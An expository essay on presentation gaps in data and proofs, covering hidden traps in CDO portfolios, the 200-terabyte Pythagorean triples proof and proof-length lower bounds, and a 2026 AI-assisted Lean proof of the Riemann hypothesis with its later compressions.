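A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect the rigging without knowing which groups are bad. She would check every possible set of 80 groups to see whether some CDOs contain far too many loans from that set. A random distribution would almost never produce such a concentration, so finding one would show that the bank had rigged the CDOs. However, there are about 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 groups, which is too many for any real buyer to check.

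In a portfolio this small, a laptop could find the rigged CDOs by comparing CDOs in pairs, because two ordinary ones have about 40 groups in common and two rigged ones have about 75. In larger portfolios, the bank can choose the numbers so that this and all other known shortcuts fail. Suppose there are N groups and M CDOs of D loans each, and m of the CDOs are rigged, each taking d loans from a set of about n bad groups. One condition is that (md²/n)² grows more slowly than MD²/N as the portfolio gets larger. Under this and a few similar conditions, Arora and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a rigged portfolio from a random one.

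This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP and nobody has proved it, but researchers rely on similar ones. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) uses the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can detect a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other if the group is small enough. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) gives long minimum running times for finding a hidden dense cluster, also under an unproved assumption. Such assumptions concern what happens as problems grow, so a buyer can't use them to determine whether a trap in a particular portfolio is too hard to find.

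Arora and colleagues show, under a related assumption, that buyers may be unable to find the trap even after losing money if some good groups default as often as bad ones. In the simplest model buyers can find it, because every loan in the bad groups has defaulted. But if default rates range from 20 to 80 percent in good groups and from 50 to 80 percent in bad ones, half of the good groups look just like bad ones.

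The "lemon cost" measures the damage as the fall in expected payout when the number of bad groups rises from zero to its maximum and the bank places the bad loans where they do the most harm. The table assumes ten times as many groups as CDOs and 10,000 loans in each CDO, and it leaves out constant factors. In the table, n is the average number of bad groups.

| What the bank sells | Cost if buyers can rule out a trap | Cost if they can't |
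|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | n | n |
| CDOs that pay all or nothing | 0.1n | 3.2n |
| CDOs that pass on losses gradually | 0.001n | 0.03n |

Buyers who can't rule out a trap in an all-or-nothing CDO would be better off buying the loans directly. However, CDOs that pass on losses gradually are more common, and these still protect buyers from most of the damage. The worst case in the model is an all-or-nothing CDO made of other all-or-nothing CDOs, where a trap raises the cost from almost nothing to N/4, a large part of the loans' total value.

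Banks can also hide bad loans without difficult mathematics. A shorter article with the same title, *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, mentions the SEC's 2010 allegation that Goldman Sachs let an investor who was betting against mortgages help select particularly bad ones for a product called Abacus. The buyers didn't know how Goldman selected the mortgages, and they lost almost $1 billion within a few months.

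### What it would cost to reveal the trap

In the example with 1,000 CDOs, the bank could reveal the trap in about a page by listing the 80 groups and the 100 rigged CDOs. With that list, a buyer could check in seconds that these CDOs contain 60 loans from those groups instead of eight.

A buyer with unlimited computing power could work out the list from the public record of which loans are in which CDO. In Simon's terms, the record with the list and the record without it are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent. By publishing the list, the bank could therefore present the same content in an easier form with almost no effort. In a portfolio large enough to hide the trap, the presentation gap would be enormous. Publishing each group's default rate as well would add new content, because nobody could derive it from the record.

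The budget in the test should cover only the effort of producing a clearer version, not the profit the bank would lose from the trap if it published the list. If lost profits counted, the senders with the most to hide would have the best excuse for being unclear.

Computer scientists believe that an honest bank has no simple way to prove that its portfolio doesn't contain a trap, so buyers have to assume the worst. Arora and colleagues estimate what this costs a bank that values a dollar's worth of loans at 90 cents in cash, when a tenth of the groups are bad. If the bank sells the loans directly, it loses about 6.2 percent of what the portfolio would be worth with no bad groups. If it sells CDOs instead, it loses about 2.3 percent when buyers can rule out a trap and about 8.5 percent when they can't, close to the 9 percent it would lose by selling nothing.

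The bank may instead be able to prove that it followed an honest procedure. Arora and colleagues suggest that it could distribute the loans using random numbers from a trusted public authority. Share prices could also supply the random numbers. *On the Use of Financial Data as a Random Beacon* estimates that the daily closing price of each share in the Dow Jones index contains 6 to 9 bits of randomness, and proposes a way to collect these into 128-bit seeds that anyone can verify. The bank would have to number its loans and publish its method before the prices came out. Otherwise, it could try different numberings until one suited it. Buyers could then repeat the procedure and check that they got the same CDOs. But a real bank has other constraints when it assembles a CDO, so it may not be able to distribute its loans purely at random.

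Regulators could also require a safer design. Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, showed that if sellers must build derivatives in a certain form, the placement of bad loans hardly affects the derivatives' value. Requiring that form would protect buyers without anyone having to search for a trap. But the safer derivative is a different product, so a bank that chose a riskier design and described it as clearly as possible would still have a presentation gap of zero, like the phone company with its millions of plans.

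## Proofs whose length depends on the language

A proof is also data, but its receiver has a definite use for it, which is to learn whether a statement is true. In 2016, three computer scientists produced a proof that filled almost 200 terabytes.

Three positive whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. Suppose someone wants to colour every whole number from 1 to n red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that this can be done when n is 7,824 but not when n is 7,825.

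Given a suitable colouring, a computer can check the first half in a second. Proving the second half requires ruling out every colouring of 7,825 numbers, and the number of colourings has 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues had a computer split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the colours of 12 to 49 numbers, and refute each one. This took 800 processors about two days. A person would need 10 billion years to read the refutations, according to CNRS News' *The Longest Proof in the History of Mathematics* (2016).

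The researchers instead published a 68-gigabyte certificate, which lists the cases and how the computer divided them further but leaves out the refutations. A reader's computer can rebuild the whole proof from it. The table compares the ways of sending the proof over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

| | Full proof | Compressed proof | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 200 terabytes | 14 terabytes | 68 gigabytes |
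| Download | 444 hours | 31 hours | 9 minutes |
| Rebuilding the proof | None | Decompression | 13,000 processor-hours |
| Checking the proof | 16,000 processor-hours | 16,000 processor-hours | 16,000 processor-hours |

A reader with 800 processors can rebuild the proof from the certificate in about 16 hours, so the certificate is the easiest version for her. With 100 processors she would need 130 hours, and would do better to download the compressed proof. The researchers could also have sent only their program and its settings. This would be by far the shortest version, but like the program that generates the chess table, it would be slow to unpack, because the reader would have to repeat all 35,000 processor-hours of computation.

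None of these versions helps a person understand the result. Heule and colleagues call such proofs "a giant heap of random information". But they also found a short account of why the limit is 7,825. Once someone fixes the colour of one number, every successful colouring up to 7,824 gives the same colours to 2,304 of the numbers. In particular, 5,180 and 5,865 always share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 always share the other. Since

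5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

neither colour is left for 7,825. A reader can verify both equations by hand, but she has to trust the computer that the four colours are forced.

### A shorter proof, ten years later

Heule and colleagues asked whether their theorem had a proof that people could read, or whether their enormous list of cases was the best possible. Ten years later, Leng (2026), in *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples*, gave a short proof that every red and blue colouring of the positive whole numbers contains a Pythagorean triple in one colour. Leng first asked ChatGPT Astra about any finite number of colours. When it hadn't found an answer after ten hours, he asked for a new proof for two colours, which it found. He later rewrote the result in more detail.

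The proof represents red as +1 and blue as −1. Multiplying the three values in a triple in pairs and adding the products gives 3 if the triple has a single colour. If it has both colours, two values match and the third differs, so the products are one +1 and two −1s, which add up to −1. If a colouring had no triples in a single colour, the sum would be −1 for every triple, and so would its average over any collection of triples. Leng constructs collections for which the average approaches a sum of squares, which can't be negative, so no such colouring exists.

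Leng's theorem implies that the colouring must fail at some finite number, so a specialist who wants only that result can now read a few pages instead of the 200 terabytes. She must also accept the results Leng takes from earlier papers, one of which is 52 pages long. The theorem doesn't give the number, so showing that the colouring fails at 7,825 still takes something like the computer's proof. *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* (Xiao, 2026) mentions a second new proof, by Wesley, that uses only linear algebra and counting. The question remains open for three or more colours.

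Even if Heule and colleagues had claimed only that the colouring fails eventually, it would not have been obfuscation to leave out Leng's proof. That proof makes essential use of papers published in 2017 and 2025, so they could not realistically have found it. Someone who published 200 terabytes today to prove only that weaker claim would have much less excuse.

Some machine proofs are much easier to shorten. The mathematician Terence Tao challenged people to find alternatives to a complicated 62-step proof by an automated prover. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule, 2026) presents a tool that cut that proof to 20 steps and another from 151 steps to 10.

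### Pigeons and resolution

Ten years without a shorter proof didn't show that none existed, but for some statements mathematicians can prove that every proof under a fixed set of rules is long. The classic example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that n pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n − 1 holes.

These proofs use resolution, a simple system behind most modern programs for solving logic problems. Every line of a resolution proof is a list of claims joined by "or". The only rule lets us conclude "P or Q" from "x or P" and "not x or Q", because x is either true or false. A refutation is a proof that some assumptions can't all be true. To build one, we apply the rule until we reach an empty list, which is a contradiction.

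Take pigeons A, B and C, and holes 1 and 2. We assume that every pigeon is in some hole and that no two pigeons share one. The first four steps are:

| Step | From | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "B is in 1 or B is in 2" and "A is not in 1 or B is not in 1" | A is not in 1 or B is in 2 |
| 2 | "C is in 1 or C is in 2" and "A is not in 1 or C is not in 1" | A is not in 1 or C is in 2 |
| 3 | Step 1 and "B is not in 2 or C is not in 2" | A is not in 1 or C is not in 2 |
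| 4 | Steps 2 and 3 | A is not in 1 |

Four more steps with the holes swapped give "A is not in 2". Two final steps combine these conclusions with "A is in 1 or A is in 2" and reach the contradiction, so the refutation takes ten steps.

In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the number of steps in even the shortest proof grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi found a simpler argument in 1996. They consider only arrangements in which all but one of the n pigeons have a hole each and every hole is filled. In these arrangements, "pigeon A is not in hole 1" means that one of the other pigeons is in hole 1. Each line of a refutation therefore becomes a list of pigeon–hole pairs, at least one of which must hold.

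Beame and Pitassi begin by showing that every refutation contains a very long line. For each line, they count how many pigeons have to be in some hole for the line to follow. The starting assumptions need at most one pigeon, and the final contradiction needs all n. A line needs no more pigeons than the two lines it came from combined, so the count can't jump from below n/3 to above 2n/3, and some line must need between n/3 and 2n/3 of the pigeons. That line has to list at least one pair for every combination of a pigeon it needs and a pigeon it doesn't, which makes at least 2n²/9 pairs.

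Now suppose that a refutation has fewer than 2^(n/20) long lines, meaning lines with at least n²/10 pairs. Each long line contains at least a tenth of all possible pairs, so some pair, such as "F is in 3", appears in at least a tenth of the long lines. If we permanently put F in hole 3, those lines become true and can be removed. The rest becomes a refutation for one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. After fewer than 0.329n repetitions, no long lines are left. But more than 0.671n pigeons remain, and by the first part of the argument their refutation must contain a line with more than n²/10 pairs. This is a contradiction, so every refutation has at least 2^(n/20) lines.

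With 2,000 pigeons, the proof would have more than 10³⁰ lines. A computer writing a billion lines a second would need 40 trillion years to write it. But a person can prove the same thing in one sentence: if each of 1,999 holes has at most one pigeon, the holes hold at most 1,999 pigeons, so at least one of the 2,000 is left out.

Resolution has no short way to express "at most 1,999 pigeons". Extended resolution adds a rule that lets the writer give a new name to a combination of earlier claims. In 1976, Stephen Cook used this rule to write a short proof, which works by removing the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon left. So if 2,000 pigeons fit into 1,999 holes, then 1,999 fit into 1,998, and so on down to two pigeons in one hole, which is impossible. The new names describe each smaller arrangement. The proof's length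 grows roughly as n⁴, so the same computer could write it in hours.

A sender can therefore sometimes prove that a message has no shorter version, which is almost never possible for a file of random data. But the proof applies to only one language. For example, a ferry company that has to explain why it left a car behind might send the regulator a million-line resolution proof that 20 cars don't fit into 19 spaces, and point out that resolution proofs of such facts are necessarily long. Since the regulator understands counting, the company could have sent one sentence, and nearly all the effort of reading the proof is presentation gap. The company's excuse would work only if the receiver were a program that accepted only resolution proofs.

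### Doing without lemmas

Mathematicians shorten their proofs mainly with lemmas, intermediate results proved once and then used repeatedly. In formal logic, the rule that permits this is called cut. The logician Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that anything provable with cut in standard logic can also be proved without it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal 2026) goes through the argument, which replaces each use of a lemma with simpler ones until none are left.

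Boolos (1984), in *Don't eliminate cut*, showed how much longer this can make a proof. A simplified version of his example starts with a row of dominoes numbered from 0. Domino 0 falls, and every domino that falls knocks over the next one. We want to prove that domino 2¹²⁸ falls.

Without lemmas, we have to go through the dominoes one at a time, which takes about 3.4 × 10³⁸ steps. A lemma makes the proof much shorter. If a falling domino always brings down the one x places further on, it also brings down the one 2x places further on, because we can make the jump twice. Jumps of one place work, so applying the lemma 128 times shows that jumps of 2¹²⁸ places work. Boolos calculated that the proof in his example takes fewer than 3,280 symbols (about two pages) with lemmas and more than 10³⁸ without them.

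In general, the increase in length can be far greater. *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) shows that removing lemmas can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2. The tower's height is nearly the depth of the most deeply nested formula in the original proof. The logician Harvey Friedman, quoted in *Explosion and Cut Required* (Heck, 2022), gives an example of a proof that takes about ten pages with lemmas but would not fit in the solar system without them.

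Lemmas are sometimes not enough to make a proof short. Heck also describes Boolos's later paper "A Curious Inference", in which the length of the shortest proof depends on whether the language has variables for sets of numbers. Boolos defined a function f such that f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, and f(4, x) grows faster still. He then asked for a proof that f(5, 5) has a certain property, given that 1 has it and that x + 1 has it whenever x does. With variables for sets of numbers, the proof takes less than a page. In ordinary first-order logic, where variables stand only for the numbers themselves, even a proof with lemmas needs at least f(4, 4) symbols, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos.

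Kurt Gödel had announced a general result of this kind, now called his speed-up theorem, in 1936. It compares a formal system for arithmetic, S, with a stronger system, T, that also includes statements about sets of the objects in S. For any computable function h, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many statements provable in both systems whose shortest proof in S is longer than h(k), where k is the length of the shortest proof in T.

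Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later found a simple argument for a related case, where T is S plus one new axiom G that S can't prove. For any statement φ, T has a short proof of "G or φ", because G is an axiom. If h bounded the length of the shortest proofs in S, a computer could find out whether S proves "G or φ" by checking every proof up to that length. But S proves "G or φ" exactly when S together with "not G" proves φ, and no computer can decide in general what such a system proves. So no computable h is large enough.

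For data, by contrast, changing the programming language adds at most a fixed number of bits to the shortest description. Shorter proofs seem to give a sender good reason to use the strongest language available, but a proof in T convinces only a receiver who accepts the extra axioms. If she doubts G, the longer proof in S may be the only one she can use.

Heule and colleagues thought something similar might happen with Pythagorean triples. Perhaps the colouring eventually fails for any number of colours, but the only proofs for each number are like theirs, and their length grows so fast as colours are added that the general statement has no proof in the usual foundations of mathematics.

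### Searching for a short refutation

Even if a short proof exists in a language that both sides accept, the sender still has to find it. A computer can find the shortest resolution refutation by trying all refutations in order of length, so its length is computable, unlike that of a file's shortest description. But this search is far too slow for all but the smallest problems.

Atserias and Müller (2019) proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that, unless P = NP, no method can find refutations even reasonably close to the shortest in time bounded by a fixed power of r + s, where r is the size of the original problem and s is the length of the shortest refutation.

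Their proof starts with a logic problem F, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every item on a list of conditions. Solving such problems efficiently in general would mean that P = NP. From F, they construct a second problem, G(F), which roughly states that F has a short resolution refutation. There are two cases:

- If F has a solution, then G(F) is false and has a short refutation. Take the values that solve F and go through the supposed refutation of F line by line. Every line must be true for these values, because resolution never leads from truths to a falsehood. But the last line is a contradiction, so the supposed refutation can't exist.
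- If F has no solution, then refuting G(F) would mean proving that F has no short refutation. Atserias and Müller show that this takes exponentially many steps, if it is possible at all.

Anyone with a fast method for finding short refutations could therefore test whether F has a solution by running the method on G(F) for a limited time. F has a solution if and only if the method finds a refutation in that time. If G(F) has size 10,000, the short refutations have roughly 10,000 lines and the long ones roughly 2¹⁰⁰, so a fast method would fail even if its refutations were allowed to be many times longer than the shortest.

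The result assumes only P ≠ NP, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect it. Atserias and Müller also mention a result by Mertz, Pitassi and Wei that assumed the hypothesis and is therefore no longer supported.

A sender accused of missing a shorter refutation can reply that no known efficient method always finds one. This is a good defence against an accuser who says only that a shorter refutation must exist. Even if she produces one, the sender may have been unable to find it, like the clerk with the digits of pi.

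But this defence is limited, because the theorem shows only that every efficient method fails on some problems, and the sender's problem may not be one of them. Kondylidou and colleagues' tool works well on many proofs from automated provers, and running such a tool for an hour takes few resources. If an hour would have cut a proof from 151 steps to 10, the sender has a poor excuse for not trying it.

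The sender may also have known the short refutation from the start. She could choose values first, build a problem F that they solve, and then construct G(F). She could use the values to write a short refutation of G(F), but publish a padded one a thousand times longer. If she chose F well, nobody else could easily find the short one. She would be in the same position as the casino with its secret seed, and the theorem would not excuse the length of her refutation.

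### Convincing without explaining

The proofs so far let a reader check every step, but she may not need to. A single false step can ruin an ordinary proof, and a reader who checked a few hundred random lines out of trillions would almost certainly miss it. In 1992, computer scientists proved the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem, which shows that anyone with a complete proof can rewrite it in a longer form that a reader can check by reading only a few random bits. If the statement is false, she will find a problem at least half the time, whatever the sender has written. After 40 independent checks, the chance of accepting a false statement is less than one in a trillion.

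Joe Kilian showed in the same year that the sender doesn't have to transmit the whole rewritten proof. She first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, which stops her from changing it later. She then reveals only the bits that the checker asks for, with evidence that they match the fingerprint. Suppose that the rewritten proof has 10¹⁸ bits, the checker asks for ten of them in each of 40 rounds, and the evidence for each bit consists of 60 fingerprints of 32 bytes. The whole exchange then takes about 770 kilobytes. A laptop could check it in seconds, compared with 16,000 processor-hours for the Pythagorean proof. But preparing it could take an enormous amount of computing, possibly more than the sender could reasonably do.

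If the content is only that the theorem is true, such an exchange is by far the easiest presentation. Like a summary, it is not equivalent to the full proof in Simon's sense. In a variant called a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns only that the statement is true. A mathematician with an elegant two-page argument could keep it secret, convince everyone this way and have a presentation gap of zero. Anyone who wanted to know why the theorem is true would disagree with that result, and would have to argue that the reasons are part of the content.

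Very little explanation would be lost for the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes its 200-terabyte proof as "a pure certificate", which a program verified and nobody read. According to *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025), the proof of a similar result, that the Schur number S(5) is 160, takes up 2 petabytes.

A full proof still has an advantage for a reader who wants to trust as little as possible. The short exchange leaves a tiny chance of error and assumes that nobody can forge the fingerprints. A full proof has neither weakness, though its reader still has to trust the program that checks it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes the mathematician Oscar Lanford's demand that anyone who relies on a computer proof should prove the program correct and understand how the operating system works.

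*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) partly meets this demand. The researchers rebuilt the Pythagorean proof, which came to 175 terabytes, and converted it to a more detailed format that took up 389 terabytes. They then checked it with a formally verified program. This took 2,608 processor-days, about four times as long as the original check, but used at most 67 megabytes of memory. For a reader who trusts only simple, verified programs, the longer proof was better. She still has to trust that the logic problem correctly represents the question about triples, but the program that Heule and colleagues wrote to generate the problem has only 19 lines, so she can read it herself.

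A mathematician who wants to settle the case of three colours would get little help from either the 770 kilobytes or the 389 terabytes. Leng's trick with +1 and −1 works only for two colours, but she can at least see from his proof which step she would have to replace.

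## AI-written proofs released as code in 2026

Ten years passed before anyone found a short alternative to the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as 17 million lines of code, and within five days there was a version less than 0.5% as long.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. According to Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof fills 175,187 files. The files are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and they build on mathlib, Lean's main shared library of human-reviewed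 mathematics. The code came with a four-page announcement but no paper explaining the argument.

Alpöge wrote that the paper version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that it would be "obviously inappropriate" to post such "slop". Three days later he admitted that the page count was a joke, saying "I find big number extremely hilarious". The real figure was 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He had apparently used the Lean code to make the written version as long as he could. He said of the proof, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), a French news summary written by AI agents, adds that he said his code was full of waste, apologised for the confusion and passed on Terence Tao's advice not to make jokes in scientific papers.

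The correction hardly affects his excuse. Reading 60,000 pages at five minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take 625 days.

People who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true didn't have to read any of it. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained how to test AI-written Lean code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises his test as four questions: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it exploit a bug in Lean?

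The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reported that the proof had passed on all four points. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of mathlib, and dozens of people had compiled the code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the exported proof in less than 28 minutes. The communities left it to others to explain the proof's ideas.

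### Shorter versions within two weeks

Only one of the code files contained comments, according to Jay's (2026) article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Jay also reports that the final argument made up only 6.6 percent of the proof. The rest developed the tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics that mathlib lacked. A human author would have cited textbooks for much of this, so some of the length came from the language and its library.

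Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything the final theorems didn't use. This removed at most about 8 percent, and the remaining code never compiled.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a rewrite he had made with colleagues and Claude over a few days. It proves the same five theorems, with identical statements. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and the readable edition has about 300,000, along with a guide and extensive comments. Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day, and six checking programs accepted it.

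Jay estimates that a paper version of the compact edition would have fewer than 1,300 pages, scaling down from Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000. The same calculation gives about 310 pages if it starts from 60,000. Neither estimate is reliable, because each line of compact code probably needs more explanation than a line of the original.

Two mathematicians also began to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of three AI systems and posted the first version one day after the release. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an estimate about prime numbers. Both texts leave the hardest part unproved.

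| Version | Date | Length | Complete proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's code | 20 November | 17.4 million lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide, first version | 21 November | 164 pages | No |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 22 November | 265 pages | No, it relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses |
| Compact edition | 25 November | 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Readable edition | 25 November | 300,000 lines | Yes |
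| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | Short | No, a central estimate is missing |

### Did the release obfuscate?

A receiver may want to compile the proof herself instead of trusting the people who already have. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The compact edition takes one to two hours on an ordinary machine if mathlib is already compiled. The presentation gap is therefore at least 19 hours of computing if the budget covers a few days of work by several researchers. If the budget is one day, the compact edition exceeds it and the gap may be zero.

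A receiver learns almost nothing about why the hypothesis is true by compiling the code. A paper would help her more, but by early December nobody had written a complete one, so its absence is weak evidence of obfuscation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expected that distilling the ideas would take years.

An outline was much easier to produce. The illustrated guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* sums up the argument in three steps:

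1. Number theory gives an upper limit on a certain weighted sum over primes, which holds throughout arbitrarily late ranges of numbers.
2. If the function that Riemann studied had a zero to the right of a certain line, the sum would break this limit somewhere in those ranges.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

Alpöge's announcement did name some of the ideas. According to the passage quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the argument derives from one by Stepanov about a related problem and chains together about √X operations called theta lifts, where X is the length of the sum. A specialist could learn something from this, but it doesn't explain how the 175,187 files are organized. Rubinstein hadn't worked on the proof, yet he had 164 pages of explanation after a day. So even if the sender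 is expected to spend only two days on an explanation, the release fails the test for a mathematician who wants to find her way around the argument.

De Toffoli and Duede make a more radical objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible and give people insight, so the code Alpöge presented isn't a proof at all, not even a badly presented one. The presentation gap compares versions with the same content, so it can't capture this objection.

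In Alpöge's defence, he may not have understood the argument well enough to explain it. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he expected others to massively simplify the proof, "likely immediately". According to Mowshowitz's account of Alpöge's timeline, Alpöge and Claude reached the full result on 16 November, four days before the release. Delaying the release would have kept a correct proof from everyone who could help simplify it.

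Leaving out the prose also avoided a problem with an earlier AI proof, which OpenAI had announced for a question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in a preprint that the written proof didn't match the accompanying Lean code. According to Aryal, the paper needs four additional derivatives in one place where the Lean version uses five. A Lean check doesn't verify a written proof that differs from the code, but readers may trust the written proof anyway. But this is a reason to label an explanation as a draft, as Rubinstein did, rather than leave it out.

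### How much do a proof's lemmas shorten it?

Alpöge guessed that most of his proof was unnecessary. Aryal measured one kind of waste in another large body of AI-written Lean code, the library that OpenAI released in October 2026. Boolos's dominoes showed that lemmas can shorten a proof enormously, and Aryal wanted to know how much they do in practice.

When Lean compiles a proof, it turns the text into a tree in which every node is a step. Aryal compares the size of this tree with the size it would have if the author had named no intermediate claims and had written out the proof of each one wherever it was needed:

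κ = log₂ (size without named claims / size as written)

One of his examples proves that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The author first proves a ≤ c, names this claim, and then uses it to get a ≤ c + 1. In a simplified count, each lemma, assumption and mention of a named claim is one node, and introducing the name adds another. Proving a ≤ c takes three nodes (a lemma and two assumptions), naming it takes one, and the last step takes two, for a total of six. Without the name, the three-node proof goes directly into the last step, for a total of four. So κ = log₂(4/6) = −0.58, which is negative because naming the claim made the proof longer.

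A claim whose proof has p nodes saves space if the author uses it u times and

(u − 1) × p > u + 1

A claim that the author uses only once therefore never saves any.

Authors can also miss chances to shorten a proof by naming repeated arguments. Suppose a proof uses a 10-node argument four times and a 6-node argument three times, and has 4 other nodes. Without names, it has 40 + 18 + 4 = 62 nodes. Naming both arguments reduces this to (10 + 4 + 1) + (6 + 3 + 1) + 4 = 29 nodes, which saves log₂(62/29) = 1.10 bits. Naming only the shorter argument leaves 40 + 10 + 4 = 54 nodes and saves 0.20 bits, or 18 percent of the available compression (0.20/1.10). For a whole library, Aryal adds up the bits over all proofs before dividing.

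His laptop couldn't handle all 524 projects in OpenAI's library, so he compiled 96 chosen at random. He compared their proofs with mathlib's and with those of two human research efforts, leaving out proofs of fewer than ten steps.

| | mathlib | Human research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs measured | About 143,000 | 3,195 | About 26,000 |
| Proofs that named claims make longer | 13% | 26% | 40% |
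| Share of available compression realised | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, for proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

The last row matters because Lean authors can use automated tactics, which are commands that find part of a proof. Some of these write long, repetitive records into the tree, and authors cannot name the steps inside them. Of OpenAI's proofs, 21 percent use automation, compared with 4 percent in mathlib. This accounts for most of the difference in median length, which is 27 steps for OpenAI's proofs and 18.5 for mathlib's. The human research proofs are slightly longer, with a median of 29.

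Mathlib is also a demanding standard because reviewers shorten and rewrite its proofs before accepting them, and contributors write general lemmas for others to reuse. The human research projects are a fairer comparison because, like OpenAI's, they aim at particular results, but there are only 11 of them. The 31 percent therefore reflects the tools and the lack of editing as well as the way AI writes proofs, though the gap of 55 to 82 percent without automation suggests that a real difference remains.

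This difference is small in absolute terms. Aryal's averages imply that the best choice of named claims would shorten a typical OpenAI proof by about 10 percent and a typical mathlib proof by about 2 percent. Most of these proofs repeat few steps, so even one that achieves a low share of the available compression gives the reader little extra to read.

But Aryal counts only exact repetitions. If an author proves the same thing separately for 3, 5 and 7, a mathematician would replace the three arguments with one lemma about any number, but Aryal's measure doesn't count that reduction. In the Riemann proof, deleting unused code removed at most 8 percent of the lines while rewriting removed 99.6 percent, which suggests that such rethinking matters much more than tidying up.

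### The cost of shortening a proof

Some AI proofs are long partly because developers reward models only for correctness. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Lean proof that the AI system Seed-Prover wrote for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof has 4,357 lines and is 16 times as long as the informal version.

They trained a fairly small language model to shorten such proofs. A simple program first removes commands that do nothing. The model then proposes many shorter versions, and Lean rejects those that no longer prove the theorem. The process repeats from the shortest version that still works. They measured length in tokens, the small units a program splits Lean code into.

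| Source of the problems | Proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly school competitions | 194 | 334 tokens | 75 tokens | 87% |
| PutnamBench, a university competition | 75 | 1,468 tokens | 811 tokens | 57% |
| 2025 Olympiad | 4 | | | 49% |

The percentages in the last column weight every proof equally, and short proofs shrink the most. Someone reading all the PutnamBench proofs would read only 45 percent fewer tokens, since 811 is 55 percent of 1,468.

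For the first two sets, the researchers ran six rounds of 64 attempts and two rounds of 1,024, for a total of 2,432 attempts per proof. If each attempt took ten seconds, one proof would take almost seven hours of computing. The Olympiad proofs needed about ten times as many samples. Much of the shortening happens in the early attempts, though. With a single attempt, one version of the model shortened the miniF2F proofs by 63 percent, but the PutnamBench proofs by only 15 percent.

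Senders therefore have a better excuse for not running such a tool when a proof is longer, and ProofOptimizer's results are weak evidence about a proof of 17 million lines.

Newer tools go beyond this. Aryal mentions LeanPolish, a 2026 release of tens of thousands of small, verified edits that compress Lean proofs, and other 2026 work that reorganises AI-written proofs into reusable lemmas. Reorganising proofs is closer to what Sernau's team had to do.

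### Fewer tokens and easier reading

Gu and colleagues wanted to make proofs easier to understand, but their results are about length, which they chose partly because a computer can measure it. They also report that 28 percent of the shortened proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast as the originals, which helps a receiver who only compiles them.

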